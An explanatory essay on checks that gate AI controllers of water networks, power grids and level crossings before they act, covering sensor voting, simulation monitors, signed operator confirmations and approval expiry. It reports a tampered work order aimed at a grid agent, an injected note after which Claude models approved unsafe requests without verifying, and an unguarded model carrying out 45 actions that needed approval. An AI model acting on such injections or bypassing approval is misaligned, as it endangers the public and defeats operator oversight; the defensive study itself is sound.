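The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but sensors at the same point can fail together. They may connect to the main through one thin pipe that can freeze or clog, or one technician may have calibrated all three wrongly. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the vote fails about 0.0012 of the time, four times as often as the formula predicts. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared cause, and a fourth sensor on the same pipe would hardly reduce it. The disagreement test does not detect this kind of failure, because three sensors behind a frozen pipe all give the same reading.

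Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of failure. A flow meter further along the main would still register a burst after the pressure sensors had frozen. This is one reason to use alternative sensors to prompt human intervention, as CISA and its partners suggest.

### Stale and missing data

At 2:06, two of the district's three sensors read 4.3 bar while the third still shows 5.0. The timestamps explain the difference, because the third sensor last reported at 1:48. SCADA screens often go on displaying the last value they received, so an old reading can easily pass for a current one. The basic rule is to pause when

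*t*(now) − *t*(last reading) > *T*,

where *T* is a few times the normal interval. Three minutes would do for a sensor that reports every minute.

A controller that pauses only when a reading's timestamp is too old can miss a frozen instrument that keeps sending the same number with a fresh timestamp. Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so the controller can also pause when a reading has not changed for, say, twenty minutes. This works badly with an instrument that rounds to the nearest tenth of a bar, because a healthy reading may then stay constant all night. Relay stations can also make old values look current by stamping them with their own clocks, which engineers can avoid by recording the time at the sensor.

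Data also tends to go missing when the operator is busiest. A storm that cuts power to forty pumping stations can pause every action that depends on them within a few minutes. The outage may also change the pressure, so the operator sees an alarming drop without the readings that would explain it. Federal pipeline rules partly address this problem by requiring back-up power for the remote communications of rupture-mitigation valves, unless on-site staff monitor and control the valves. PHMSA accepts that such valves may not be feasible where a company cannot establish reliable communications.

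### Readings that break a physical law

Water that enters a district has to leave it or stay in it. With *Q*(in) and *Q*(out) as the measured flows and *A* as the rate at which water accumulates in tanks, the residual

*R* = *Q*(in) − *Q*(out) − *A*

should be close to zero. Suppose that 200 litres a second enter the district, that the meters on the way out account for 150, and that the tank levels are steady. Fifty litres a second are missing.

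Meters are never exact, so the controller has to compare the residual with its likely error. If the two flow measurements have independent standard errors of 4 and 3 litres a second, the standard error of their difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5 litres a second. A common rule is to pause when the residual exceeds three standard errors, which here is 15 litres a second. The missing 50 litres a second is far above this threshold, but a leak of 10 litres a second would not trigger a pause, however long it lasted.

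The balance shows that water is leaving through an unmetered route, but not necessarily through a leak. If a fire crew has opened several hydrants, the residual looks just like a burst. Pausing the increase in pump speed would then reduce the pressure in the crew's hoses, so even a pause can do harm. In gas networks, a pipeline can take in more than it delivers for hours, because gas compresses as the pressure inside rises. A balance that leaves out this stored gas will show a false leak every evening.

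Power grids have more measurements and more laws to check them against. Companies that run grids use state estimation, a calculation that finds the set of voltages that best fits all the readings at once. The software then works out what each meter should have read. If *z*ᵢ is a reading, *e*ᵢ the calculated value and *σ*ᵢ the meter's standard error, the total misfit is

*J* = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)² / *σ*ᵢ².

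When ordinary noise is the only error, *J* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with an average equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With 30 readings and 20 unknowns, the average is 10, and *J* exceeds 23.2 about 1% of the time. With a pause threshold of 23.2, the system would therefore pause falsely in about 1% of these checks. To find the bad reading, engineers divide each difference by its standard error and look first at the largest result.

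This test depends on spare measurements. If only one meter covers part of the grid, the calculation fits its reading exactly, and the residual is zero even when the meter is badly wrong. If a circuit breaker is falsely reported as closed, the software models the wrong network and may flag good meters as faulty. Errors that together satisfy the network's equations leave *J* unchanged, and an attacker who knows those equations can design such errors.

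### Equipment that is not where the controller put it

A valve that a crew left half closed after a repair lowers the pressure downstream, much as a burst does. Before the controller proposes closing the main, it should therefore check that the valves upstream are as far open as it last commanded. If *u* is the commanded position and *y* the reported one, the rule is to pause when

|*y* − *u*| > *d*

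after the equipment has had time to move. In the water-main case every valve upstream reports fully open, as commanded. That removes one harmless explanation and, together with the 50 missing litres a second, makes a burst more likely.

Circuit breakers often report their position through two contacts, one that closes when the breaker is open and another that closes when it is shut. If both contacts are closed, something is wrong. If neither is closed, the breaker may be moving, so the controller should wait a fraction of a second before it pauses.

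A position sensor usually sits on the mechanism that drives a valve. If the shaft between the mechanism and the gate snaps, the sensor will show a closed valve while water flows through. The pipeline regulations on eCFR require companies to be able to monitor both the position of a rupture-mitigation valve (open, closed or partly closed) and the pressure on each side of it. They waive remote monitoring of an automatic shut-off valve's position if the company can use pressures or flow rates to identify and locate a rupture. A utility could use the same pressure readings to verify that a valve has closed, as long as it knew what readings to expect.

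### Unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

The patterns so far would work with any controller. With a learned model, the equipment and sensors may be sound but the situation unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, a new pumping station could suddenly create conditions that the water controller's model wasn't trained on. CISA and its partners warn that models can become less accurate on data that differs from their training data, and that changes to a production process can affect their performance.

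One test measures how far the current readings lie from the training data, allowing for the way readings normally move together. Take pressure and flow as an example. Let *a* and *b* be their distances from average, in standard deviations, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. The squared distance is

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

Pressure usually falls as flow rises, so suppose their correlation *ρ* is −0.8. A pressure 1.5 standard deviations below average with a flow 1.5 above average gives a squared Mahalanobis distance *D*² of 2.5, which is unremarkable. The same pressure with a flow 1.5 below average gives 22.5. If readings during ordinary operation follow a normal distribution, only about 1% would exceed 9.2. Neither the low pressure nor the low flow would have broken its own limit, but the combination is unusual and may mean that the upstream supply has failed.

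A burst pipe can easily pass this test, because low pressure with high flow occurs every morning in the training data and a burst at 2 a.m. produces the same combination. The test can tell them apart only if the engineers include the time of day among the inputs. Unfamiliarity is also a poor measure of danger, since readings on a public holiday may differ more from the training data than readings from a broken pipe.

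The other test triggers a pause when the model's confidence is low. If the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to a burst, 0.30 to heavy demand and 0.08 to a faulty sensor, a controller with a threshold of 0.9 would pause because the highest probability is only 0.62. The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are accurate, so engineers have to check on past cases that the model is right about nine times in ten when it assigns a probability of 0.9. Even a model that passes this check can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when the input is unlike its training data, so high confidence should never cancel a pause that another pattern has triggered.

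CISA and its partners suggest that as a company's processes mature, its software safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints towards detecting more sophisticated faults. Keeping the fixed setpoints as well would be prudent, since they still work when a learned detector has drifted.

### People and objects in the danger zone

British level crossings, where roads cross railways, have one of the longest-running checks for people in the way of a machine. At crossings with full barriers, a signaller traditionally made this check. *Near miss between a train and heavy goods vehicle near Craven Arms*, an official account of a July 2024 incident, describes the procedure at a crossing beside a signal box. The signaller starts the warning lights, lowers the barriers, looks for anything trapped between them, and presses a "crossing clear" button, which works only after the equipment has confirmed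 that the barriers are down. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch says the signaller at Helpston makes the same check through the signal box's windows.

Cameras let signallers check crossings they could not see from the window. But according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, a busy signaller can make a mistake, a poor picture can hide a person whose clothes blend into the background, and one signaller can watch only a limited number of screens. As the railway moved signallers into larger centres, it needed a check that did not depend on a signaller.

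Network Rail, which runs the main British network, gave the check to radar and lidar at many crossings. Radar finds objects from the echoes of radio waves, while lidar uses pulses of infrared light. The lidar supplements the radar near the ground, where a child might have fallen, and both have to report that the crossing is clear. GlobalSpec's *Signalling Design Handbook*, a catalogue entry for Network Rail's design standard, gives the sequence. When all the barriers are fully down and the detector reports the crossing clear, the signals may let the train through, provided that no other interlocking prevents it. A data logger records the operation. In symbols, the train may proceed only if

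barriers down AND radar clear AND lidar clear AND no other lock applies.

Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings* says that a detector must find a small child or a person who has fallen over, yet ignore newspapers, empty boxes and falling snow. Video software can confuse a cardboard box with a child and works poorly in fog. Lidar may react to fog droplets, and dirt on its window can put it out of service. Loops buried in the road detect metal, so they cannot detect pedestrians. An early Italian system that used microwave beams met the highest safety integrity level but was so sensitive to rain, condensation and temperature that it was often unavailable. The article rates radar more favourably, but a radar manufacturer helped with the article.

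Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), favours the change. Its *Principles for managing level crossing safety* (2021) asks railways to consider an automatic system that detects people or obstructions before a train may enter, and says that obstacle detection can reduce human error and signallers' workload. The accident record is consistent with this but cannot prove it. ORR's *Level crossings* counts 136 obstacle-detection crossings in May 2025. Its tables for April 2013 to March 2023 list no deaths or vehicle strikes at such crossings, and four deaths and four vehicle strikes at crossings that signallers check by camera.

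However, there are more camera crossings than obstacle-detection crossings. ORR's table lists 44 camera crossings, but its rows add up to 400 less than the printed total, so the true figure is probably 444. If obstacle-detection crossings were as dangerous as camera crossings, 136 of them would be expected to have about 1.2 deaths over the decade, with roughly a 30% chance of none. Having no deaths would be even less surprising if some of them opened partway through the decade.

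Level crossings also have a safe way to pause. If the detector can't confirm that the crossing is clear, the signals stay red and the train stops, which causes a delay but leaves everyone safe. The water utility has no equally safe way to pause and fewer means of detecting people. It could fit a switch to the hatch of each valve chamber so that an open hatch blocks any command to the valve inside, but this wouldn't protect a worker who closes the hatch behind him.

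### How many pauses are false

A utility that installed all these triggers would catch more hazards and would also interrupt its operators more often. Suppose that the controller takes 10,000 actions a month and that 10 of them would be hazardous. A trigger catches 95% of the hazardous ones and also pauses 2% of the harmless ones. Each month the operators see

0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209 pauses.

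Only 9.5 of these pauses, or about 4.5%, involve hazardous actions. Harmless actions outnumber hazardous ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a small false-trigger rate of 2% accounts for most of the pauses. That rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% for half of the pauses to be real. CISA and its partners therefore tell companies to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. With about seven pauses a day, nearly all for harmless actions, operators may also start to confirm without looking.

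Combining patterns changes these figures a great deal. The table assumes that every pattern has the same accuracy and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for pausing | Pauses a month | Share that are real | Hazardous actions missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 209 | 4.5% | 6 |
| Both of two patterns | 13 | 69% | 12 |
| Either of two patterns | 406 | 2.5% | 0.3 |
| At least two of three patterns | 22 | 46% | 0.9 |

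Requiring two patterns to fire before pausing removes 98% of the false triggers, because both have to misfire on the same harmless action. It also nearly doubles the number of missed hazards, since either pattern can prevent a pause by failing to fire. Pausing when either pattern fires misses fewer hazards but causes more false triggers. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single pattern because, as with sensors, one faulty result is outvoted by the other two.

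The gains from requiring two patterns shrink quickly when their errors are related. A rate-of-change test and a cumulative-sum test on the same pressure sensor will often be wrong together because one bad reading affects both. If half of one pattern's false triggers also set off the other, requiring both leaves about 109 pauses a month, only 8% of them for real hazards. The utility still misses about 12 hazards a year, as it would if the errors were unrelated, but avoids far fewer false pauses. Pressure and flow balance make a better pair, although open hydrants can still cause false triggers in both.

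The number of sensor patterns required to trigger a pause should depend on the action. For routine pump adjustments, requiring two independent patterns is reasonable if automatic protection would prevent the worst outcomes. For an action that could cut off a hospital's supply, a single pattern should trigger a pause. The utility should accept the extra false triggers, which will be few because such actions are rare.

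A utility with 200 harmless pauses a month can measure its false-trigger rate fairly quickly. Its detection rate is much harder to measure. Ten hazardous actions a month give it about 120 cases a year, and it may not learn that it missed one until something breaks. If hazardous actions occur once a year, it will have to estimate the detection rate from staged faults and simulations.

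## Testing the action in simulation before asking

A sensor trigger can show that something is wrong with the water main, but not what would happen if the valve closed. To find out before anything moves, engineers can try the action on a digital twin, a computer model of the equipment that they keep in step with live measurements. The software copies the current state into the model, applies the proposed action to the copy and calculates the state that would follow. With *x* as the current state, *a* as the action and *f* as the model, the action passes if

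*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*,

where *S* is the set of acceptable states, such as those in which every pressure stays between its limits.

The controller's next step depends on the simulation result and the action's place in the tier table. It can release a pump adjustment that passes. A proposal to close a hospital's main goes to the operator with the prediction, even if it passes. If an action fails in simulation, the system can refuse it, or send it to the operator when refusing might also do harm.

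### What the operator of the water main learns

A water utility would probably run this check in EPANET, a program from the US Environmental Protection Agency. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes EPANET as the standard for modelling water distribution. Utilities can keep EPANET models current with SCADA data.

Suppose the utility has set two limits for the check. The hospital needs at least 1.8 bar, and no more than 15 litres a second may go missing from the district. At 2:08 the controller simulates the closure it wants and two alternatives, with invented results:

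| Option | Pressure at the break | Pressure at the hospital | Water lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valve open | 4.3 bar | 3.8 bar | 50 litres |
| Partly close it | 2.5 bar | 2.0 bar | 38 litres |
| Close it fully | 0 bar | 0 bar | None |

No option meets both limits, so a rule that released only passing actions would release nothing, which has the same effect as choosing the first row. The controller therefore sends all three rows to the operator.

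Partial closure would reduce the hospital's pressure by nearly half but the leak by only a quarter. The flow through a hole of fixed size varies with the square root of the pressure, so the leak would fall from 50 litres a second to 50 × √(2.5 / 4.3) ≈ 38.

The model can also estimate how long the hospital's water would last after a full closure. If the hospital has a 36,000-litre tank and uses 5 litres a second at night, the water lasts two hours. The operator already knew that closing the valve would cut off the hospital, but now has a deadline for restoring the supply.

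The simulation can't confirm that the pipe has burst, because it would predict much the same pressures if a fire crew were drawing the missing water from hydrants. The operator still has to call the fire service to check.

EPANET also leaves out the pressure surge from closing a valve quickly. In a pipe half a metre wide, water flowing at 200 litres a second moves at about one metre a second, and stopping it abruptly can add roughly 10 bar upstream if the pipe is stiff. EPANET changes valve settings instantaneously. *Stability and Controllability Margins of Water Network Hydraulics* (2026) presents a model with smoother transitions and predicts that the model's results will differ from EPANET's when a valve on a trunk main closes quickly. The utility would need a separate surge calculation, or a fixed rule that large valves close slowly.

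### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built such a check for language-model agents that propose actions on a power grid. One danger he describes is a tampered work order that instructs an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command would be correctly formatted but could still overload other lines or cut off part of the network.

The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can only submit proposals to a separate program, the monitor. Each proposal must be one of four actions: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a share of the load at one point, or do nothing. Each action has fixed fields, such as a line number or a quantity in megawatts, and the monitor rejects a proposal whose fields are missing or out of range. It then applies the action to a read-only copy of the grid's state and runs a power-flow calculation.

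A grid operator can't send power down a chosen route. Electricity spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths that oppose it least. A power-flow calculation works out what each line will carry, given what the generators feed in and the customers take out. Rafy uses the "DC" version, which despite its name is a simplified model of an alternating-current grid. It ignores voltage levels and losses, so the equations become linear. The flow on the line between points *i* and *j* is

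*f*ᵢⱼ = *b*ᵢⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ),

where *b*ᵢⱼ measures how easily the line carries power and *θ* is the timing of the alternating voltage at each point, expressed as an angle. The software finds the angles at which the power entering each point equals the power leaving it.

Suppose three identical lines connect points A, B and C in a triangle, and each can carry 80 megawatts. A generator at A supplies 90 megawatts to a town at C. The direct line carries 60 megawatts, and the detour through B, which is twice as long, carries 30. If an agent disconnects the direct line, all 90 megawatts go through B and overload both remaining lines.

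After this calculation, the monitor checks that the network is still connected, that no line or generator exceeds its limits, and that the action does not disconnect too much load, in total or at critical sites. If every condition holds, it releases the command. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the violated limits, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It also logs each decision with a code computed partly from the previous entry, which makes later tampering detectable.

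Rafy proves that no released command can lead to a state outside the encoded limits, assuming that every request to the equipment passes through the monitor, the equipment executes only what the monitor releases, and the model predicts exactly every quantity that the limits refer to. Engineers can work towards the first two assumptions by removing other routes to the equipment, though one forgotten maintenance connection would make both false. No model of a real grid fully satisfies the third.

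For the experiment, Rafy used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. He invented the line ratings because the standard case has none that would constrain the actions. He used a random proposal generator in place of a language model, and set it to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time in 500 "attacked" trials and 6% of the time in 500 ordinary ones.

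The attacked trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. Checking only the format stopped none of them, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield released none, and it blocked no safe action in any of the 1,000 trials. But it checked actions with the same model that was used to define which ones were unsafe, so, as Rafy acknowledges, the result shows only that the program follows its own rule.

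His other experiment is more informative because it gave the monitor inaccurate data about the grid. When the load at each point could differ from its measured value by up to 20%, the monitor accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less than their ratings in the model, it accepted 30.09%, and even a 5% overstatement led it to accept 10.24%. Random load errors partly cancel out, while overstated ratings err in the same direction on every line. A rating can easily be too high on a hot, still day, when a line sheds heat poorly. Engineers could enter lower ratings to allow for this, but the monitor would then block some safe actions.

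The tests covered one action at a time. They did not examine voltage problems, failures that spread from line to line, or a series of commands that are dangerous only in combination.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A pass/fail test is of little use when the plant is already in trouble, as the water main shows. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands control to a safety system if it finds no acceptable plan in time. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes software that compares each proposal with doing nothing, using a model that projects 30 minutes ahead. The test plant is a simulated reactor and distillation column. If no proposal would fully restore normal operation, the software ranks proposals that avoid an automatic shutdown above those that lead to one, and later shutdowns above earlier ones. It sends the best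 proposal to the plant only if that proposal improves on doing nothing.

In one example, a drum was leaking. Without the simulation check, the language-model agent lowered the drum's target level, so the plant drained it faster and shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the agent had done nothing. With the check, the system reduced production instead and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

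The overall results are mixed. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with two of the four small language models in the study:

| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | GPT-5 nano, deciding when events occurred | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding when events occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
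| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Simulation helped considerably in one column and hardly at all in the other two. The fixed rules did at least as well in all three columns without predicting anything. With another model, Qwen3 8B, however, the rules led to one more stop than having no check. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

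The simulation's model also matched the plant exactly, and the plant's clock stopped while the software was deciding. A real control room would have neither advantage. With GPT-5 nano deciding when events occurred, a decision with the simulation check took 118 seconds on average. In the fastest scenario, an unattended plant shut down about seven minutes after the fault.

In four loss-of-cooling scenarios, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, so it recommended escalation. A simulation can therefore help an operator even when it finds no solution, because it shows early that no automatic options remain.

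### When the checker shares the agent's mistake

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines checks that rely on wrong measurements. The test grid is a simulated local network with 123 connection points and 26 solar power systems. An operator caps how much power these systems may export, and an agent can propose raising the caps. If the systems export too much, the voltage exceeds its limit of 5% above nominal.

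The agent and the checker both use an estimate of the grid's state that depends partly on reports from the solar systems. If those reports are false, the agent may propose an unsafe increase, and the checker may approve it even though its calculation is correct. Their agreement adds no assurance because both relied on the same false reports. Voting among sensors has the same weakness when they all take readings through the same pipe and it freezes.

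Xia calls evidence independent if whatever corrupted the original data could not also have corrupted the evidence. Here that evidence comes from customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel. The experiments covered 1,654 requests, all designed to bring the voltage close to the limit. The attack cases used solar reports falsified in a way that standard tests for bad data usually missed.

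| Check | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests rejected with accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing meter readings with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculating from meter readings | 3% | 21% |
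| Recalculating, with a small trial step | 3% | 22% |

A wider margin is a poor remedy because it rejects most safe requests, and an attacker who knows the margin can account for it. Querying the solar systems again returns the same false data.

The meter readings help most when the checker uses them in place of the estimate. It takes the measured voltage *y*, adds the rise Δ that the model predicts from the action, and approves the request only if

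*y* + Δ ≤ limit

at each of the four points it checks. When Xia instead fed the same readings into the estimate, the false reports outweighed them. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct calculation 8%.

The prediction needs independent inputs too. Attacks designed against the new check at first got 87% of unsafe requests through, because the predicted rise still depended on what the solar systems reported. Xia then calculated the rise from the operator's own caps, which reduced the figure to 20%. That is still a serious weakness, and the true rate may be higher because the simulated attacker chose from a limited set of strategies.

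Ordinary mistakes in the records were harder to catch. Local grids usually have three sets of live wires, called phases, and if the records list a solar system under the wrong phase, the model adds its power in the wrong place. A smart meter may not reveal the error, because the checker uses the same records to decide which phase the meter is on. The ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests in these cases. Recalculating from the meters and adding the trial step reduced this to 12%. In the trial step, the system applies a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual change with the prediction.

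Xia also used Anthropic language models as the agent. When the models had access to the meters, they read them in 89% to 100% of cases without being required to, and the false reports alone never led them to cause a violation. But after someone inserted a note saying verification was unnecessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. In a later test, the two models could call the independent check themselves and nearly always did. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all of them came from requests it had wrongly passed. A compulsory check still protects against an agent that skips it, but it can't make up for poor evidence.

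The water utility could use the same method with a telephone. The model puts the hospital's pressure at 3.8 bar and predicts that partial closure would lower it by 1.8 bar, to 2.0. Suppose the hospital's engineer reads 3.4 bar from a gauge on the building's own supply. The operator can subtract the predicted fall from that reading:

3.4 − 1.8 = 1.6 bar.

This is below the hospital's minimum of 1.8 bar, so the operator should reject partial closure even without knowing why the model is wrong. A trial step would be less useful here, because a large gate valve has little effect on the flow until it is nearly shut.

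### Letting a language model choose the calculation

In the systems above, engineers decided in advance which calculation would test an action. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) let a language model choose the calculation, but conventional software performs it. Their system answers control-room staff's questions about a model of the Greek transmission network.

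The language model can request any of nine approved tools, such as a power-flow simulation for a given hour. Separate software checks the tool's name and inputs, limits the number of steps, and runs the calculation. The language model writes an answer with reference codes where the numbers should go, and the software replaces the codes with the numbers. If a simulation finds no solution, the system reports that the assessment is unavailable. Otherwise, the failed simulation could easily look like a clean result, because it produces no list of violations.

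Three tools need an operator's approval because they have what the authors call side effects. One simulates the loss of power lines and the other two start forecasts. None of them opens a breaker or changes a generator's output, so the experiments test whether the software enforces approval, not whether the approved actions are safe for a grid.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including routine questions, missing data, failed services and attempts to manipulate the model. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small language model, for 590 runs in total. The model chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5% of the runs where they scored this, and it completed 93.7% of all tasks. In every run, the software used only approved tools, kept to the step limit, took no action with side effects until it had approval, and inserted only numbers that came from a calculation or a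 validated input. It also followed these four rules in another 1,416 runs with four language models.

With the layer removed, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without getting it, and every number was supported in only 39.2% of its answers. When the layer stayed and simple routing logic replaced the model, all four rules still held, but the system chose the right tool in only 77.4% of cases. The protection came from the software around the model. However, the runs repeated a fixed set of tasks, so they can't show how often the layer would fail in daily use.

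The grid model is also crude. It has 35 connection points and divides the country's measured load equally among its load points, so its result for a particular line could be far from reality. The other two grid studies also used small networks. All three calculate only the steady state that follows an action, which can look acceptable even if a generator would trip during the transition.

Some of the failures in the Greek study would be hard for an operator to notice. In three runs, the model requested a power-flow simulation for the wrong hour, and the software returned accurate numbers for that hour. In three others, the model was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but proposed simulating the loss of only one. The approval step worked as designed each time, but the request was wrong. An operator would have caught the mistake only by comparing the proposal with the original question.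 In these tests a program approved the proposals in place of an operator, and no person reviewed the proposals in the other experiments either. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with people that will measure, among other things, whether operators notice when an answer draws on the wrong data.

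## How a confirmation is exchanged

By 2:08 the water controller has prepared a proposal to close the valve and a prediction of the effects. It must then show both to the operator and get an answer that authorises only this closure. The answer must come from the operator, not a program, and must still be appropriate for the state of the network when the valve starts to move. Power companies have a two-step command that solves part of this problem.

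### Select-before-operate

IEC 61850 is the international standard for communication in electrical substations. *IEC 61850 control model*, a manual page for the SCADA product WinCC OA, describes how a program opens or closes a circuit breaker under the standard. With select-before-operate, the program sending the command, called the client, must reserve the breaker before opening or closing it.

The client first sends Select for one breaker. If the breaker is free, the device that controls it reserves it for that client and starts a timer. Until the reservation ends, the device refuses requests for that breaker from every other client, as Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* specifies. The client must send Operate before the timer runs out, or the device releases the breaker and the client has to select it again. The client can also send Cancel to withdraw a command the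 device has not yet carried out.

A relay manual, *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, shows the messages that follow a successful close command. The device accepts Operate, reports one position code while the contacts are moving and another when they have closed, then sends a "command termination" message and ends the reservation.

The client needs its own time limit in case the device never replies. COPA-DATA's *When PLC is not responding the Select command* (2022), a support note about SCADA software, describes a version that stopped waiting after 30 seconds by default. A later version had no such limit and waited until the connection failed. An operator watching the screen during that wait could easily think the breaker was about to move.

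The standard offers this sequence with "normal" or "enhanced" security. With normal security, the client gets no report on whether the operation worked. With enhanced security, the device supervises the result and reports in the termination message whether the command succeeded, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*. NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) points out that the feature has nothing to do with cyber security and proposes the name "Control with Confirmed Feedback" instead. Its example is a breaker that opens at once but then needs time to recharge the spring that drives it. The device reports the new position immediately but holds back the termination message until the spring is ready for another command.

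If an operator means to open breaker 12 but clicks on 21, select-before-operate lets them see which breaker has responded and cancel. It also prevents a substation technician and a distant control room from commanding the same breaker at once. Under direct control, where a single command moves the equipment, their conflicting commands could both get through. Enhanced security adds a check that the breaker actually moved.

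The sequence does not test whether moving the breaker is a good idea. It also doesn't establish that a person was involved.

### Proving that a person answered

*Client*, a page published by the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, includes a sample program that performs select-before-operate automatically. An AI controller could do the same, reserving a valve and closing it a fraction of a second later. The log would contain two correct steps even though no person had confirmed the action.

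IEC 61850 commands carry a label for their origin, with separate values for operators and automatic functions. But WinCC OA's manual shows that the sending software sets this label with a single bit. By default, the accompanying identifier is built from a computer name, a project name and a software driver number, so it does not identify a person.

Devices may also treat operator and automatic commands alike. In *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, Corna and Oliveira (2025) tested a device that they had set to accept commands only from its own part of the substation. It refused commands from the station's control room and the remote centre, but accepted local commands whether they were labelled "operator" or "automatic", because the standard's control authority filters commands by location.

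The second step therefore needs a credential that only the operator holds. A utility could put a separate program, called a gateway, between the AI controller and the valves, and give it the only working connection to them. The operator would sign each confirmation with a key on a smart card, and the gateway would send Operate only with a valid signature for that exact command. The controller must have no access to the key. A password that the operator types once at the start of a shift is too weak, since any program on the same workstation could then confirm actions for the rest of the shift.

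The gateway should get the signature before it reserves the valve. It can then send Select and Operate one after the other, so the reservation lasts only a moment. If it sent Select at 2:09 and held the reservation while the operator telephoned the fire service, no other control room could move the valve in the meantime.

A water utility may need the gateway even more than a power company does. Corna and Oliveira, who work for a maker of substation equipment, note that the older protocols Modbus, DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104 cannot identify where a command came from.

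### Approvals that go out of date

A genuine confirmation can still be wrong by the time the equipment acts on it. Suppose three identical power lines together carry 150 megawatts to a town, and each can carry up to 80. A crew needs to work on line A. Opening its breaker would leave 75 megawatts on each of the other two lines, so the operator approves. The controller has to finish other switching steps first, so it sends the command 45 seconds later.

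| Time | Event | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:00 | Sensors take the readings shown in the request | 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| 14:05:30 | The operator approves opening line A's breaker | 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| 14:06:10 | Line B trips | 75 MW | 0 | 75 MW |
| 14:06:15 | Line A's breaker opens | 0 | 0 | 150 MW |

Line C now carries nearly twice its limit. Automatic protection will disconnect it before it burns, and the town will lose power. The operator made the right decision at 14:05:30, and the breaker operated as approved. Reserving line A's breaker would not have helped, because the change happened on line B.

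IEC 61850 has a time-activated Operate command, which can widen the gap because the device carries it out at a set time. Protection against delayed commands is weaker. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) notes that an annex to the standard mentions a check against old commands, but only as an option.

The simplest remedy is to make each approval expire quickly. If approvals lasted 30 seconds, this one would have expired at 14:06:00, before line B tripped, but if they lasted a minute it would still have been valid. Very short limits are safer but force the operator to approve the same action repeatedly.

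Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, set the life of each approval from the state of the system. They divide the distance to the relevant limit by the average size of recent changes:

lifetime = margin / recent change per step.

An approval's age is counted from when the sensors took the readings, because the system's state starts to change immediately afterward. The readings were taken at 14:05:00, so the operator's approval was already 30 seconds old at 14:05:30.

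The rule, which gives each approval a calculated lifetime, was tested on five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that distributes jobs among servers. Without these lifetimes, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals were no longer valid eight control steps later, depending on the system. With them, the range was 0% to 1.8%. None of the systems was a power grid or a water network, and a reference program gave the approvals in place of a person. The lower rates do not measure how many sound actions the rule blocked, though in one system it did as well on average as acting without a limit.

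The rule works best for gradual change. In the power example, the margin after opening line A is 5 megawatts. If the load has recently been drifting by 0.05 megawatts a second, the approval is valid for 100 seconds, so the rule would have allowed the command sent at 14:06:15, when the readings were 75 seconds old. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can outpace their estimate.

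**Binding the approval to the state.** An approval can also lapse when something it depended on changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) implements this for business software. If a manager approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid. To detect such changes, the software has to store the facts behind each approval as well as the answer, as *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

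An approval for physical equipment needs a looser match than one for an invoice. Pressure readings change every minute, so an approval that required identical readings would lapse almost immediately. The utility should list the conditions that matter, with a tolerance for each. For the water main, the approval might hold only while the missing flow stays above 30 litres a second and the hospital's tank stays nearly full. If a fire crew shut its hydrants and the missing flow fell to zero, the approval would lapse before the valve moved. In the power example, the approval would hold only while lines B and C are both in service.

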